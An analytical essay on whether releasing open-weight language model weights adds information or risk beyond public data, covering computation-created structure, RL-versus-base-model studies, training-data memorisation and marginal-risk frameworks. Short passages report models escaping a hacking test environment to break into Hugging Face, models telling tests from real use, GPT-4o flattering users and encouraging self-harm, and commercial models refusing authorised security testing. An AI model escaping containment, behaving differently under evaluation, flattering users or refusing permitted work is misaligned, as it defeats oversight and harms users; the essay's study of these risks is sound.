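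The best example is AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in its weights came from. The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes and the learning algorithm is short, yet AlphaZero's networks have tens of millions of weights and play better than any human. By classical measures, those weights contain almost no information beyond what is in the rules, the algorithm and some random numbers.

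They answer that computation produced the information in AlphaZero's weights. Someone with unlimited computing power would not need the weights, because a short program could follow every possible line of play to the end of the game and choose perfect moves. No real computer could finish that search, so a player with limited time needs a large body of knowledge instead, including the value of a knight in a given position and which openings work. AlphaZero is close to a direct test of the no-new-information argument, because its only source was a page of public rules, and reading that page would not teach someone to play like AlphaZero.

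### The experiments

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to see when computation creates structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to rows of 64 cells and trained small language models to predict the last row from the first. They then estimated the structure and randomness in 100 million tokens of the results.

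| Rule | Shannon entropy of the last row, given the first | Apparent randomness | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | low | low |
| 30 | 0 | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | 0 | medium | high |

The programs that produced the three datasets are nearly identical and did the same amount of computing, but only the rule 54 data contained much for the models to learn. This counts against using the amount of computing in training to judge how much usable information a model contains, which a hasty reading of logical depth might encourage.

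In a second experiment, they applied rule 30 four times to rows of 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the model. After training, the model's penalty settled at one bit per hidden cell, the best possible score. This is consistent with a strategy of considering every way to fill the gaps (32 ways for five cells) and discarding those that contradict the visible results. The computing needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and the measured structure also grew. The model had apparently learned an inference procedure that the program generating the data did not use, since that program had the full row.

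An easier version used sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight. A table gave the probability that one symbol would follow another, and the researchers hid part of it from the models. The models learned both to use the visible entries and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence. Structure was higher when the models had part of the table than when they had all or none of it.

The order of the data also affected what models learned. By Shannon's measure, a chess game contains the same information whether the record gives the moves or the final position first. Finzi and colleagues trained models of 1 million to 160 million weights on games in each order, using 5 billion tokens. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and led the models to learn more structure, but this difference disappeared when training used little compute. They then fine-tuned one model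 of each kind on 50,000 examples. The two did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the one that had seen positions first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

The last experiment shows how much the measure depends on the model learning from the data. Models had to predict the result of applying rule 54 to a row 64 times. Some had to give the final row directly, while others worked through 16 stages of four steps each. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and they learned more structure as computing power increased, probably by learning how recurring patterns travel and collide. Above a certain level of computing power, the staged models suddenly did better and the measured structure dropped. The likely reason is that they had found the simple rule and had enough computing power to apply it repeatedly, so they no longer needed some of the structure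 that had partly made up for limited computing power.

These are small models on artificial tasks, and the measure does not distinguish between subjects. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. For example, a model could absorb a lot of structure about chess without learning anything that would help someone work with a virus.

### Whether information enters with the method

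The blogger Nottingham accepts most of the facts in this literature but thinks it misses the point, because information enters through the choice of processing function. The clearest case is Tiago Pimentel and Ryan Cotterell's supposed counterexample to the data processing inequality, which takes numbers drawn from a distribution with an unknown average θ and subtracts θ from each. The results are more useful to a reader than the original numbers, but only because whoever wrote the function already knew θ. Nottingham is right about this example, since the inequality does not cover a function that brings in outside knowledge of θ.

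Nottingham extends the objection to Xu's encryption example. A reader who tries every possible key gets many gibberish outputs, and needs to know something about the language to recognise the real message. The reader also needs to know how to carry out the search.

That may be true of some ciphers, but it is not true of RSA when the public key is known. A reader can factor the public number, confirm the factors by multiplying them and calculate the decryption key without knowing the language. The decryption function contains a key the reader lacked, but that key is determined by public numbers.

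Factoring methods are short and public. A single line of code can try every divisor, and the much faster method that Boudot's team used is available as free software. A reader with the number, the software and a textbook would still need 2,700 core-years of computing to find the factors, so what people gained from the 2020 announcement did not come from the method.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that a simulator can teach a risk model a lot about financial crises, but that the structure left to learn can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. The code substitutes for learning from the simulator's output only if the learner has enough time to run it. In the experiment with rule 54, eight bits described the whole rule, but models with little compute still did better by learning patterns.

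Language models are a harder case for Nottingham's opponents than factoring. Developers choose training settings and filter data based on earlier experiments, and those choices may add knowledge that is not in the public text. But the length of the training program limits how much knowledge the choices can add, and a developer can publish the program.

Nottingham's strongest point is that people learn processing functions from data, usually far more data than they later apply the functions to. Nottingham calls this learning "the hardest and most interesting task" and objects that researchers treat the functions as if they took no work to obtain. Trained weights are one such function, and releasing them lets people use the function without having to learn it themselves. If Nottingham's objection is right, it is a reason to think that a release gives people something.

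### Access under a fixed ceiling

Zenil and colleagues would rather say that computing gives a reader more access to what lies under a ceiling set by the data. They illustrate this with a list of n entries, all 0 except for a single 1 at a random position. The full list reveals the position completely, but a reader who can inspect only b entries learns on average

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits

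If a reader is looking for one entry in a list of 1,024, all equally likely, the most they can learn about which entry it is is 10 bits. A reader who inspects no entries gets 0 bits. A reader who inspects half has an even chance of finding the entry and otherwise has 512 candidates left, or 9 bits of uncertainty, so they gain 10 − ½ × 9 = 5.5 bits on average. The list is the same for both readers, and the difference in what they learn doesn't violate any theorem.

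They then define accessible information as the most that any procedure within a computing budget b can extract from the evidence. It can rise but not fall as the budget grows, and it never exceeds the ceiling. One of their examples is factoring a large integer, where the result is implicit in the input but takes substantial work to obtain. They add that describing an unlimited search does not make its result available before someone has carried it out.

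This account works well for a randomly chosen product of two primes. The ceiling is about 400 bits, and access is close to zero until someone computes the factors. But Zenil and colleagues still measure the output by mutual information, so a procedure that only copied the product would score the full 400 bits, since a reader with unlimited computing power could work out the factors from the copy. They avoid this by admitting only outputs of the kind the reader wants, such as a prediction or a decision. Xu's definition does not need that restriction, because it limits what the reader can compute from the output.

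A fixed mathematical truth is harder to handle because its entropy is zero, which makes the ceiling on accessible information zero too. By this measure, a reader gains nothing from learning whether a particular conjecture is true. Treating the conjecture as a random draw from a collection of similar ones makes the ceiling positive, but that choice is made for convenience, and it doesn't address the mathematician's question about this particular conjecture.

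Apart from that, the disagreement with Finzi and colleagues is mostly about wording. Whether training creates information or makes existing information accessible, a person who downloads the weights may learn things they could not have extracted from the data. The no-new-information argument depends on the stronger claim that this person gains nothing, and a fixed upper limit on information does not support that claim.

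The ceiling still limits the reply. Computation can bring out what public data imply, which may be a great deal in mathematics and software, but it cannot supply a measurement that nobody took or that no public record reflects. Grosso and colleagues likewise argue that later analysis cannot recover what detectors failed to capture. Zenil and colleagues therefore distinguish extra computing, which improves access to existing evidence, from observations, experiments and independent checks, which can add evidence and raise the ceiling.

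## The case that weights draw on more than public data

The proof that weights add no new information assumes that information about the world reaches them only through the public data, D. But if a developer pays a chemist to correct a model's answers, the corrections may reflect things the chemist learned in the lab and never published. So people who reject the no-new-information argument can accept the theorem. They only need to show that hardly any developer trains models the way it assumes.

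### What goes into a current model

European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the sources to report: public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data (text written by models). According to the blog post *EU AI Act training transparency*, every developer that has filed a summary lists public datasets, but their other answers differ. OpenAI and Meta report training on user data, which for OpenAI means data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex. The developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3, three European open models, report none. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 summaries and found vague and incomplete answers, so many are poor evidence either way.

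*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the post-training of a Chinese open-weight model. The developers first trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics and coding. They trained each specialist on chosen examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Other models, called reward models, guided the scoring. Finally, the developers trained a single model to imitate the specialists.

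*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later version whose developers kept standard training methods and put nearly all their effort into software that generates practice tasks with reference solutions, scoring rules and simulated environments. The paper credits this material with essentially all of the model's gains.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 173 billion tokens of recent code from GitHub alongside several synthetic collections. When NVIDIA added its synthetic legal texts to the pretraining of a smaller model, the average score on a legal test rose from 64.6 to 74.7. NVIDIA also used a reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a model on people's ratings.

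Synthetic text now makes up much of pretraining data too. About 35% of the code in the data table of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) is synthetic, counting repeated passes over the same text. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports that synthetic data is at the core of agent training for Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and that none of their developers has released that data.

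The remaining inputs, random numbers and the developer's own choices, appear in no dataset.

### How much the extra inputs can add

Let R now stand for everything except D that goes into training, from random numbers to ratings and private documents. The weights are still W = f(D, R), where f is a generic training program. For someone who already has D, the chain rule splits what R and W together reveal about the world in two ways:

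I(θ; R, W | D) = I(θ; R | D) + I(θ; W | D, R)

I(θ; R, W | D) = I(θ; W | D) + I(θ; R | D, W)

D and R together determine the weights, so the last term of the first line is zero. The last term of the second line cannot be negative. Therefore

I(θ; W | D) ≤ I(θ; R | D)

This person can learn no more about the world from the weights than they could have learned directly from the extra inputs. Fresh random numbers contribute nothing, and the rest of R can contribute at most its length in bits.

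Suppose that everything in training is public except ten million pass-or-fail grades. Each grade has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit, and all ten million carry at most 1.25 MB. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the 14 GB file of a model with 7 billion weights. The grades reach this limit only if each is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. If nine attempts in ten fail, a grade carries 0.47 bits on average, and the limit falls to about 0.6 MB.

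Now suppose the grader is a public program, such as the proof checker Lean. The model's first attempts depend only on its starting weights and some random numbers. Anyone can run Lean on those attempts and get the same grades. The grades determine the next version of the weights, which produces the next attempts, and so on to the end of training. Someone with the public data, the programs and the random numbers could repeat the whole process. For that person, the ten million grades add zero bits because they can be computed, like AlphaZero's knowledge of chess.

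If a company grades the compounds a model proposes by synthesising them and recording which ones work, each grade is a measurement that public data may not determine. A person's judgement can also draw on unpublished experience. But most ratings concern qualities such as clarity and tone, and provide no information about whether a compound is poisonous. The limit therefore depends on what θ is, and 1.25 MB of politeness ratings could provide zero bits of information about the question someone cares about.

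Written answers can hold much more information than grades. A page of 3,000 characters compresses to about a kilobyte, so 1,250 pages written by experts could hold as much as ten million grades.

| Extra input | The most it can add for someone with the public data |
|---|---|
| Private or licensed documents | Whatever they contain that public sources do not |
| Human pass-or-fail ratings | 1 bit each |
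| Text from other models | What those models took from inputs that were not public |
| Grades from a public program | Nothing |
| Fresh random numbers | Nothing |
| The developer's choices | Their length when written down |

Text from other models is the hardest input to assess because it depends on what someone else trained those models on. Text from a model trained only on public data adds nothing for a person who has that data, but text from a model trained on private laboratory notes may reveal some of their contents. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on an NVIDIA dataset that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models helped to write. Anyone who releases a model trained on that dataset has to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. Lawyers can trace those terms from one model to the next, but outsiders have no comparable way to find out whether a private fact was passed along.

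Model-based grading raises the same problem. In *Autodata* (2026), a small Qwen model was trained on 2,800 legal prompts, with Kimi-K2.6 scoring its answers. Anyone can download Kimi-K2.6, but its scores depend on training data that nobody outside Moonshot can inspect.

### Does reinforcement learning create ability?

Reinforcement learning with a public grader adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it might still add ability. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether it does or only brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining.

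*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training in which a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Each model tried a problem k times, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure known as pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised success on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell.

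Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Because a model with hundreds of attempts could guess some numerical answers correctly, they read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems each model had solved. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

Within two months, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, arguing that lucky guesses do matter on harder problems. They had another model read every solution several times and counted only answers backed by sound reasoning. By this measure, the trained model beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model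 could not have memorised the 2025 exam, which appeared after its training data ended. But the trained model showed no gain on Minerva, and the judging model could make mistakes. Yue used human readers, but they covered only a few dozen problems, so neither check settles the matter.

Saying that an ability is "already present" in a model is also meaningful only for a realistic number of attempts, k. Yue and colleagues concede that, with an astronomical number of attempts, random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Without a limit on attempts, every ability is present in every model, much as the factors of RSA-250 were present in the number. For a realistic k, the claim can be true of some tasks and false of others.

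Small artificial tasks show this most clearly, because researchers know exactly what was in the model's pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a model rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters, one step at a time. The model then had to reduce longer strings to a target letter within 256 tokens, too few to work one step at a time on the harder problems. On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to merge steps, although its pretraining data contained no merged steps. For example, the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", and the trained model would go from "bae" to "a" in one move.

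A similar result held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 attempts on four levels of 40 problems each. Before that training, it rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts.

The parts have to be there first, however. In the letter task, merging never took hold if pretraining had shown contractions mostly in isolation instead of in sequence. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports gains of up to 42% at 128 attempts on problems just beyond what pretraining covered, and failure where pretraining had included almost nothing relevant. Studies of combining skills agree only in part:

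- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made of two linked parts. Accuracy on three-part problems was 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, against 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models learned to handle longer chains only if they had studied some two-part examples before reinforcement learning began.
- In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate skills but stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

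In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models on human games and then on puzzles, and found both effects in one model. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

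One reason ordinary training stalls is that the usual method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning changed success within 256 attempts by −0.5 percentage points on average. They then had a teacher model write solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of each model's ability, trained the model on those solutions before reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Success rose by 9.8 points. Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model expands what a model can solve. In both cases, the dependable way to extend ability was to add outside text, which belongs in R.

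The newest comparisons of finished models mostly favour Yue's side. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on tasks that involve using tools over many steps. On simulated online shopping, the base version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights solved over 85% of tasks within 128 attempts, compared with 56% for the post-trained version. Post-training raised the share of tasks the model always solved from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share it never solved from 12% to 44%. The models' developers do not fully disclose their methods, so the loss may not come from reinforcement learning alone.

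In a smaller test, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, while the trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a longer run because of this result, but acknowledged that a different method might have worked. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined the internals of a one-billion-weight model at 13 points during training and found that its ability to register planted reasoning errors barely changed.

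On this evidence, standard reinforcement learning mainly makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, and under favourable conditions it builds new procedures from familiar parts. Reliability alone can matter a great deal to a user. If a base model gets one answer in 256 right, picking out that answer takes 8 bits of information, which researchers can get from an answer key but a user with a new problem often doesn't have.

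### What counts as public

Even pretraining text can include information that was meant to stay private, because crawlers copy whatever a website serves, including things its owner published by mistake. In 2025 the security company Truffle Security searched a recent snapshot of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train models on, and found nearly 12,000 passwords and access keys that still worked.

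A model can store text from its training data, including personal details. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web pages, and checked 1,800 samples they suspected were memorised. They confirmed that 604 were, and 32 of those contained contact details such as addresses or phone numbers. Some of the memorised text, including an error log from a badly configured server, had since been removed from the pages it came from. They warned that a model trained entirely on public pages could unintentionally preserve pages that were later deleted.

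Books provide the longest extracts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Most models had not memorised most books, but the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that the opening words were enough to extract nearly the whole text. Training collections have included pirated books for years, and Meta's paper on the first Llama model listed one such collection, Books3, among its sources. Pirated copies fall outside public data, but the Harry Potter extract adds little information because any library has the novel.

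An access key from a deleted page may be only 40 characters long, but because it is random, nobody could work it out from other public material, however much computing they had. If the key survives only in the weights, they hold information that the public lacks, although models seldom retain text that appeared only once in their training data.

A defender of the argument has to decide whether leaked and pirated text counts as public. If it doesn't, it is part of R, and the weights may add whatever it contains. If anything a crawler can reach is public, then D includes pages the public can no longer reach. The defender can reply that old copies often survive elsewhere, since Common Crawl keeps its past snapshots online, and that companies can cancel leaked keys. But nobody can cancel a leaked medical history, and old snapshots don't help with pages that Common Crawl never copied.

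### The models closest to the pure case

A few developers publish their training data as well as their weights, so outsiders can check what the models were trained on. The best-known examples come from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released every stage of its models' development, including the pretraining and post-training data. The largest model has 32 billion weights, roughly a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. In March 2026, Ai2 added Olmo Hybrid, a fully open model with 7 billion weights and a more efficient design.

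*Apertus* (2025) lists the source of each of its 4.18 million post-training examples. *Puro-2B* (2026) names several smaller models with published data or recipes, including Instella, OLMoE, YuLan-Mini and SmolLM3.

These datasets are public, but other models wrote much of the post-training text. About 447,000 of the Apertus examples come from NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron collection, which is mostly model-written answers. Another 299,000 come from WildChat, a set of people's conversations with ChatGPT. One training step teaches Olmo 3 to prefer answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to worse ones from a much smaller Qwen3 model. Olmo 3's developers also trained versions that skipped this step and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, but the last stages of pretraining had already included reasoning written by Qwen and Gemini models. Alibaba and Google have not published those models'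 training data.

*Project Greenhouse* (2026) does not count Ai2's research model DR Tulu as fully open. Ai2 released its own training data for the model, but DR Tulu started from another developer's weights, whose pretraining data is not fully available. Training on text from a model with undisclosed training data also raises doubt about whether the new weights draw only on public data, but the doubt is weaker because a collection of answers passes on much less of a model than its weights do.

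The no-new-information argument has a good defense for fully open models. If D includes everything the developer has published, including the model-written answers and the graded problems, then training uses nothing else except random numbers and a public program, so I(θ; W | D) is zero again. If Qwen3 did pass on something private, Ai2 made it public by releasing the dataset, and the weights added nothing to that. This defense works wherever the inputs came from, as long as people can download them. It therefore fails for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developers have released the weights but not the synthetic data used to train them.

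## The case for comparing effects instead of counting information

The number of bits a model's weights add is a poor guide to whether a developer should release them. For someone who has everything the developers of a fully open model published, the weights add zero bits about the world, whether the model can barely finish a sentence or can break into a hospital's computers. A terabyte of unpublished rainfall readings would add a great deal of information in Shannon's sense, but publishing it would endanger nobody.

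People who take this view compare the world with the release to the world without it, and ask what the release makes better or worse. This comparison is difficult, but it doesn't require them to reject the data processing inequality or to know whether the synthetic data included a private fact.

### The framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the best-known method. They define marginal risk as the additional risk that open models create relative to closed models, existing technology or some other reference point. Their framework has six steps, adapted from computer security, and assesses one kind of misuse at a time. One of their examples is the making of sexual images of real people without consent:

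1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups, who target public figures or people they know.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had made over 100,000 such images with older techniques.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals between them.
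4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict specific people, which made the task much easier for non-experts.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Many of these models run on a phone, so nobody can realistically stop them spreading, but action against specially tuned versions and against the images themselves is feasible.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if later models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

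Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models considerably increased the marginal risk of non-consensual intimate imagery. The models let more people make fake images. Counting information would not have revealed this effect, since the victims' photographs were often public and anyone could buy Photoshop.

They rated their other example, automated searching for security holes in software, as low risk. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes suggests that this judgement is out of date, although researchers ran that test, not criminals.

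Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They said that these six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, but that this did not make them wrong. They also admitted that the framework cannot settle a release decision by itself, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

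The idea spread quickly. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, organised its 2024 report around marginal risks and benefits, and the first *International AI Safety Report* used the concept in January 2025. Bengio and colleagues, whose writing group includes Kapoor and Bommasani, present marginal risk in the 2026 edition as one approach to open-weight models. They add that the effects of a release are hard to estimate because they depend on context, and that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one.

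### Why the comparison can favour either side

In 2024 the comparison favoured release. NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon more than internet sources would. A footnote mentioned AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a possible counterexample. The agency made an exception for future models trained on confidential, proprietary or heavily curated data, and for models much better at multi-step reasoning. These exceptions closely match the private-data and computation replies to the no-new-information argument.

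In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that matched OpenAI's closed o1 on several benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

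NTIA's finding is therefore no longer reliable for current models. But failing to rule out uplift does not establish that it exists, and controlled trials with novices are better evidence of whether it does.

A release also helps some groups more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by asking how soon each group would find a substitute if the developer kept the weights private. A well-funded attacker might steal a model, copy one through its outputs or use a foreign release. If a group finds substitutes at a steady rate of λ per year, then at time t a release has added

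expected gain = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the capability is to that group and e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have no substitute. The table uses Commey's assumed rates, which are not measurements.

| Group | λ | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of still having none after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% |
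| Casual attackers | near 0 | very long | near 100% |

If the model is equally useful to everyone, a release gives defenders more than it gives well-resourced attackers, who would probably have found another way to get the same help. It gives casual attackers the most, because they had no other way. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on how much harm casual attackers can do, how much protection defenders build, and how much it matters that nobody can reverse the release. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and each came out best for some choice of inputs.

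Safeguards that users can remove might still deter casual attackers, but possibly only for a while. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model, which ordinary users then only have to download. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3 and so has a stake in the rules for open models.

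An incident in July 2026 illustrates the benefit of open weights to defenders. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, recounts that OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its own models with their refusals reduced when the models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, but its defenders were working with commercial models restricted in the skills they needed. The law firm adds that commercial models regularly refuse authorised security testing, and that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do it. It also accepts that withholding weights makes attacks harder for less capable attackers, so its argument is compatible with Commey's table.

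### Compared with what?

Someone who says a model adds little risk has to say what they are comparing it with. Critics of warnings about bioweapons usually compare it with the internet, and California's law on advanced models similarly exempts information that is already public. Developers often compare a new model with other models instead.

OpenAI compared effects before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write that they put more emphasis than in earlier releases on what the model would add to existing technology, because the company could do little once the weights were out. They trained a test version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. Overall it fell short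 of o3, and in biology it was level with or slightly ahead of the open models. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The team did not give the other open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond what they already offered.

Using the internet as the baseline might have led to a different answer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that the best models came within five points of estimated expert performance. A model can therefore add little to what other models already provide, yet still offer far more knowledge than a beginner could quickly gain with a search engine. The test scores do not show what that beginner could do in a laboratory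 with the model's help.

In this invented example, 5% of beginners who attempt some harmful task succeed using only the internet. The first open-weight model raises this to 6%, and each later release adds one percentage point. Closed models stay two points ahead of the newest open one, and their safeguards are easy to get around.

| Newest open-weight release | Success rate | Gain over what came before | Gain over the internet alone | Difference from the best closed model |
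|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – | – | – |
| 1st | 6% | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| 5th | 10% | +1 | +5 | −2 |
| 10th | 15% | +1 | +10 | −2 |

Each of the ten releases looks harmless compared with closed models. A developer who accepts any release that raises beginners' success rate at the task by less than two percentage points over the previous release would approve all ten, and the number who succeed would rise from 50 to 150 in every 1,000.

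That last column depends on the closed model's safeguards being weak. If they worked perfectly, beginners could not use the model for this task, and it would be the wrong baseline. Wallace and colleagues therefore tested a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by bypassing the released model's safeguards.

NTIA's *Background* chapter sets an especially demanding test, counting a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from each of closed models, other technology such as search engines, and weights already released. The smallest of the three differences therefore determines whether a risk counts as marginal, and in the example that difference is negative up to 15%. NTIA recognized the danger and added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

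Still, the developer of the tenth model has a point, because withholding it would only lower the success rate from 15% to 14%. The rise from 5% to 15% is the combined effect of all ten releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which of these comparisons they use, and recommends that they state which one they are using. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists other baselines in use, including human performance and a company's own previous model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with the previous open release as "a slippery slope".

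One remedy is to limit the total as well as each step. If developers refused any release that took the gain over the internet above eight points, they would stop at the eighth model. But this works only if they all accept the limit, and company policies suggest they may not. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies considered competitors' models when assessing risk. Anthropic and OpenAI said explicitly that they might lower their own safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, although OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival.

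The companies assume that attackers know about the rival model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three assumptions. They also compare the situation to that of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that protecting the worker at its own mine would not have prevented the cancer, so each company's marginal contribution is zero. Courts in some countries would still hold all five liable.

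### Late evidence and missing baselines

We usually learn what a technology does by letting people use it, but with open weights that may be too late. NTIA conceded that the evidence needed to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss models, the larger of which had over 3 million downloads a month. Some harms may also go unnoticed because nobody can monitor all the copies.

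Developers can get some evidence before publishing a model's weights by testing a deliberately altered version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or by releasing the model in stages. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened access more widely through a programming interface, and published the weights last. Closed models also provide some warning because they tend to reach a given level of ability months before open ones, though their safeguards and monitoring may hide what the same ability would do without them. Publishing the weights still can't be undone, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

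Tse and colleagues would base scrutiny on how an open model compares with the best closed models, with the most intensive testing for models that surpass them and lighter checks for those well below. That saves effort, but a model with the same dangerous abilities would get lighter checks a few years later because closed models had improved. The framework partly corrects for this by suspending any release that crosses a fixed red line, whatever rivals have done, and by periodically reviewing the combined effect of past releases.

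The other common objection is that people invoke baselines far more often than they measure them. Kapoor's team found this in 2024, and according to Tse's framework two years later, most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools and closed models. This weakens claims on both sides. A study that only shows a model giving dangerous answers does not establish that the model adds risk, and developers cannot establish that it adds none unless they measure what people can do without it. The blogger 1a3orn would put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but nobody can recall released weights, which is a reason to put at least some of that burden on the developer.

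Researchers can estimate baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk if attackers did not use language models, drawing on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. This should work better for common crimes such as online fraud than for biological attacks, which have few precedents. For biological attacks, researchers can measure part of the baseline directly by giving a comparison group internet access but no model.

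## Can a model state what none of its sources states?

If training only stored and repeated public text, every true statement a model makes would appear somewhere in that text. People can test this prediction by looking at what models have produced.

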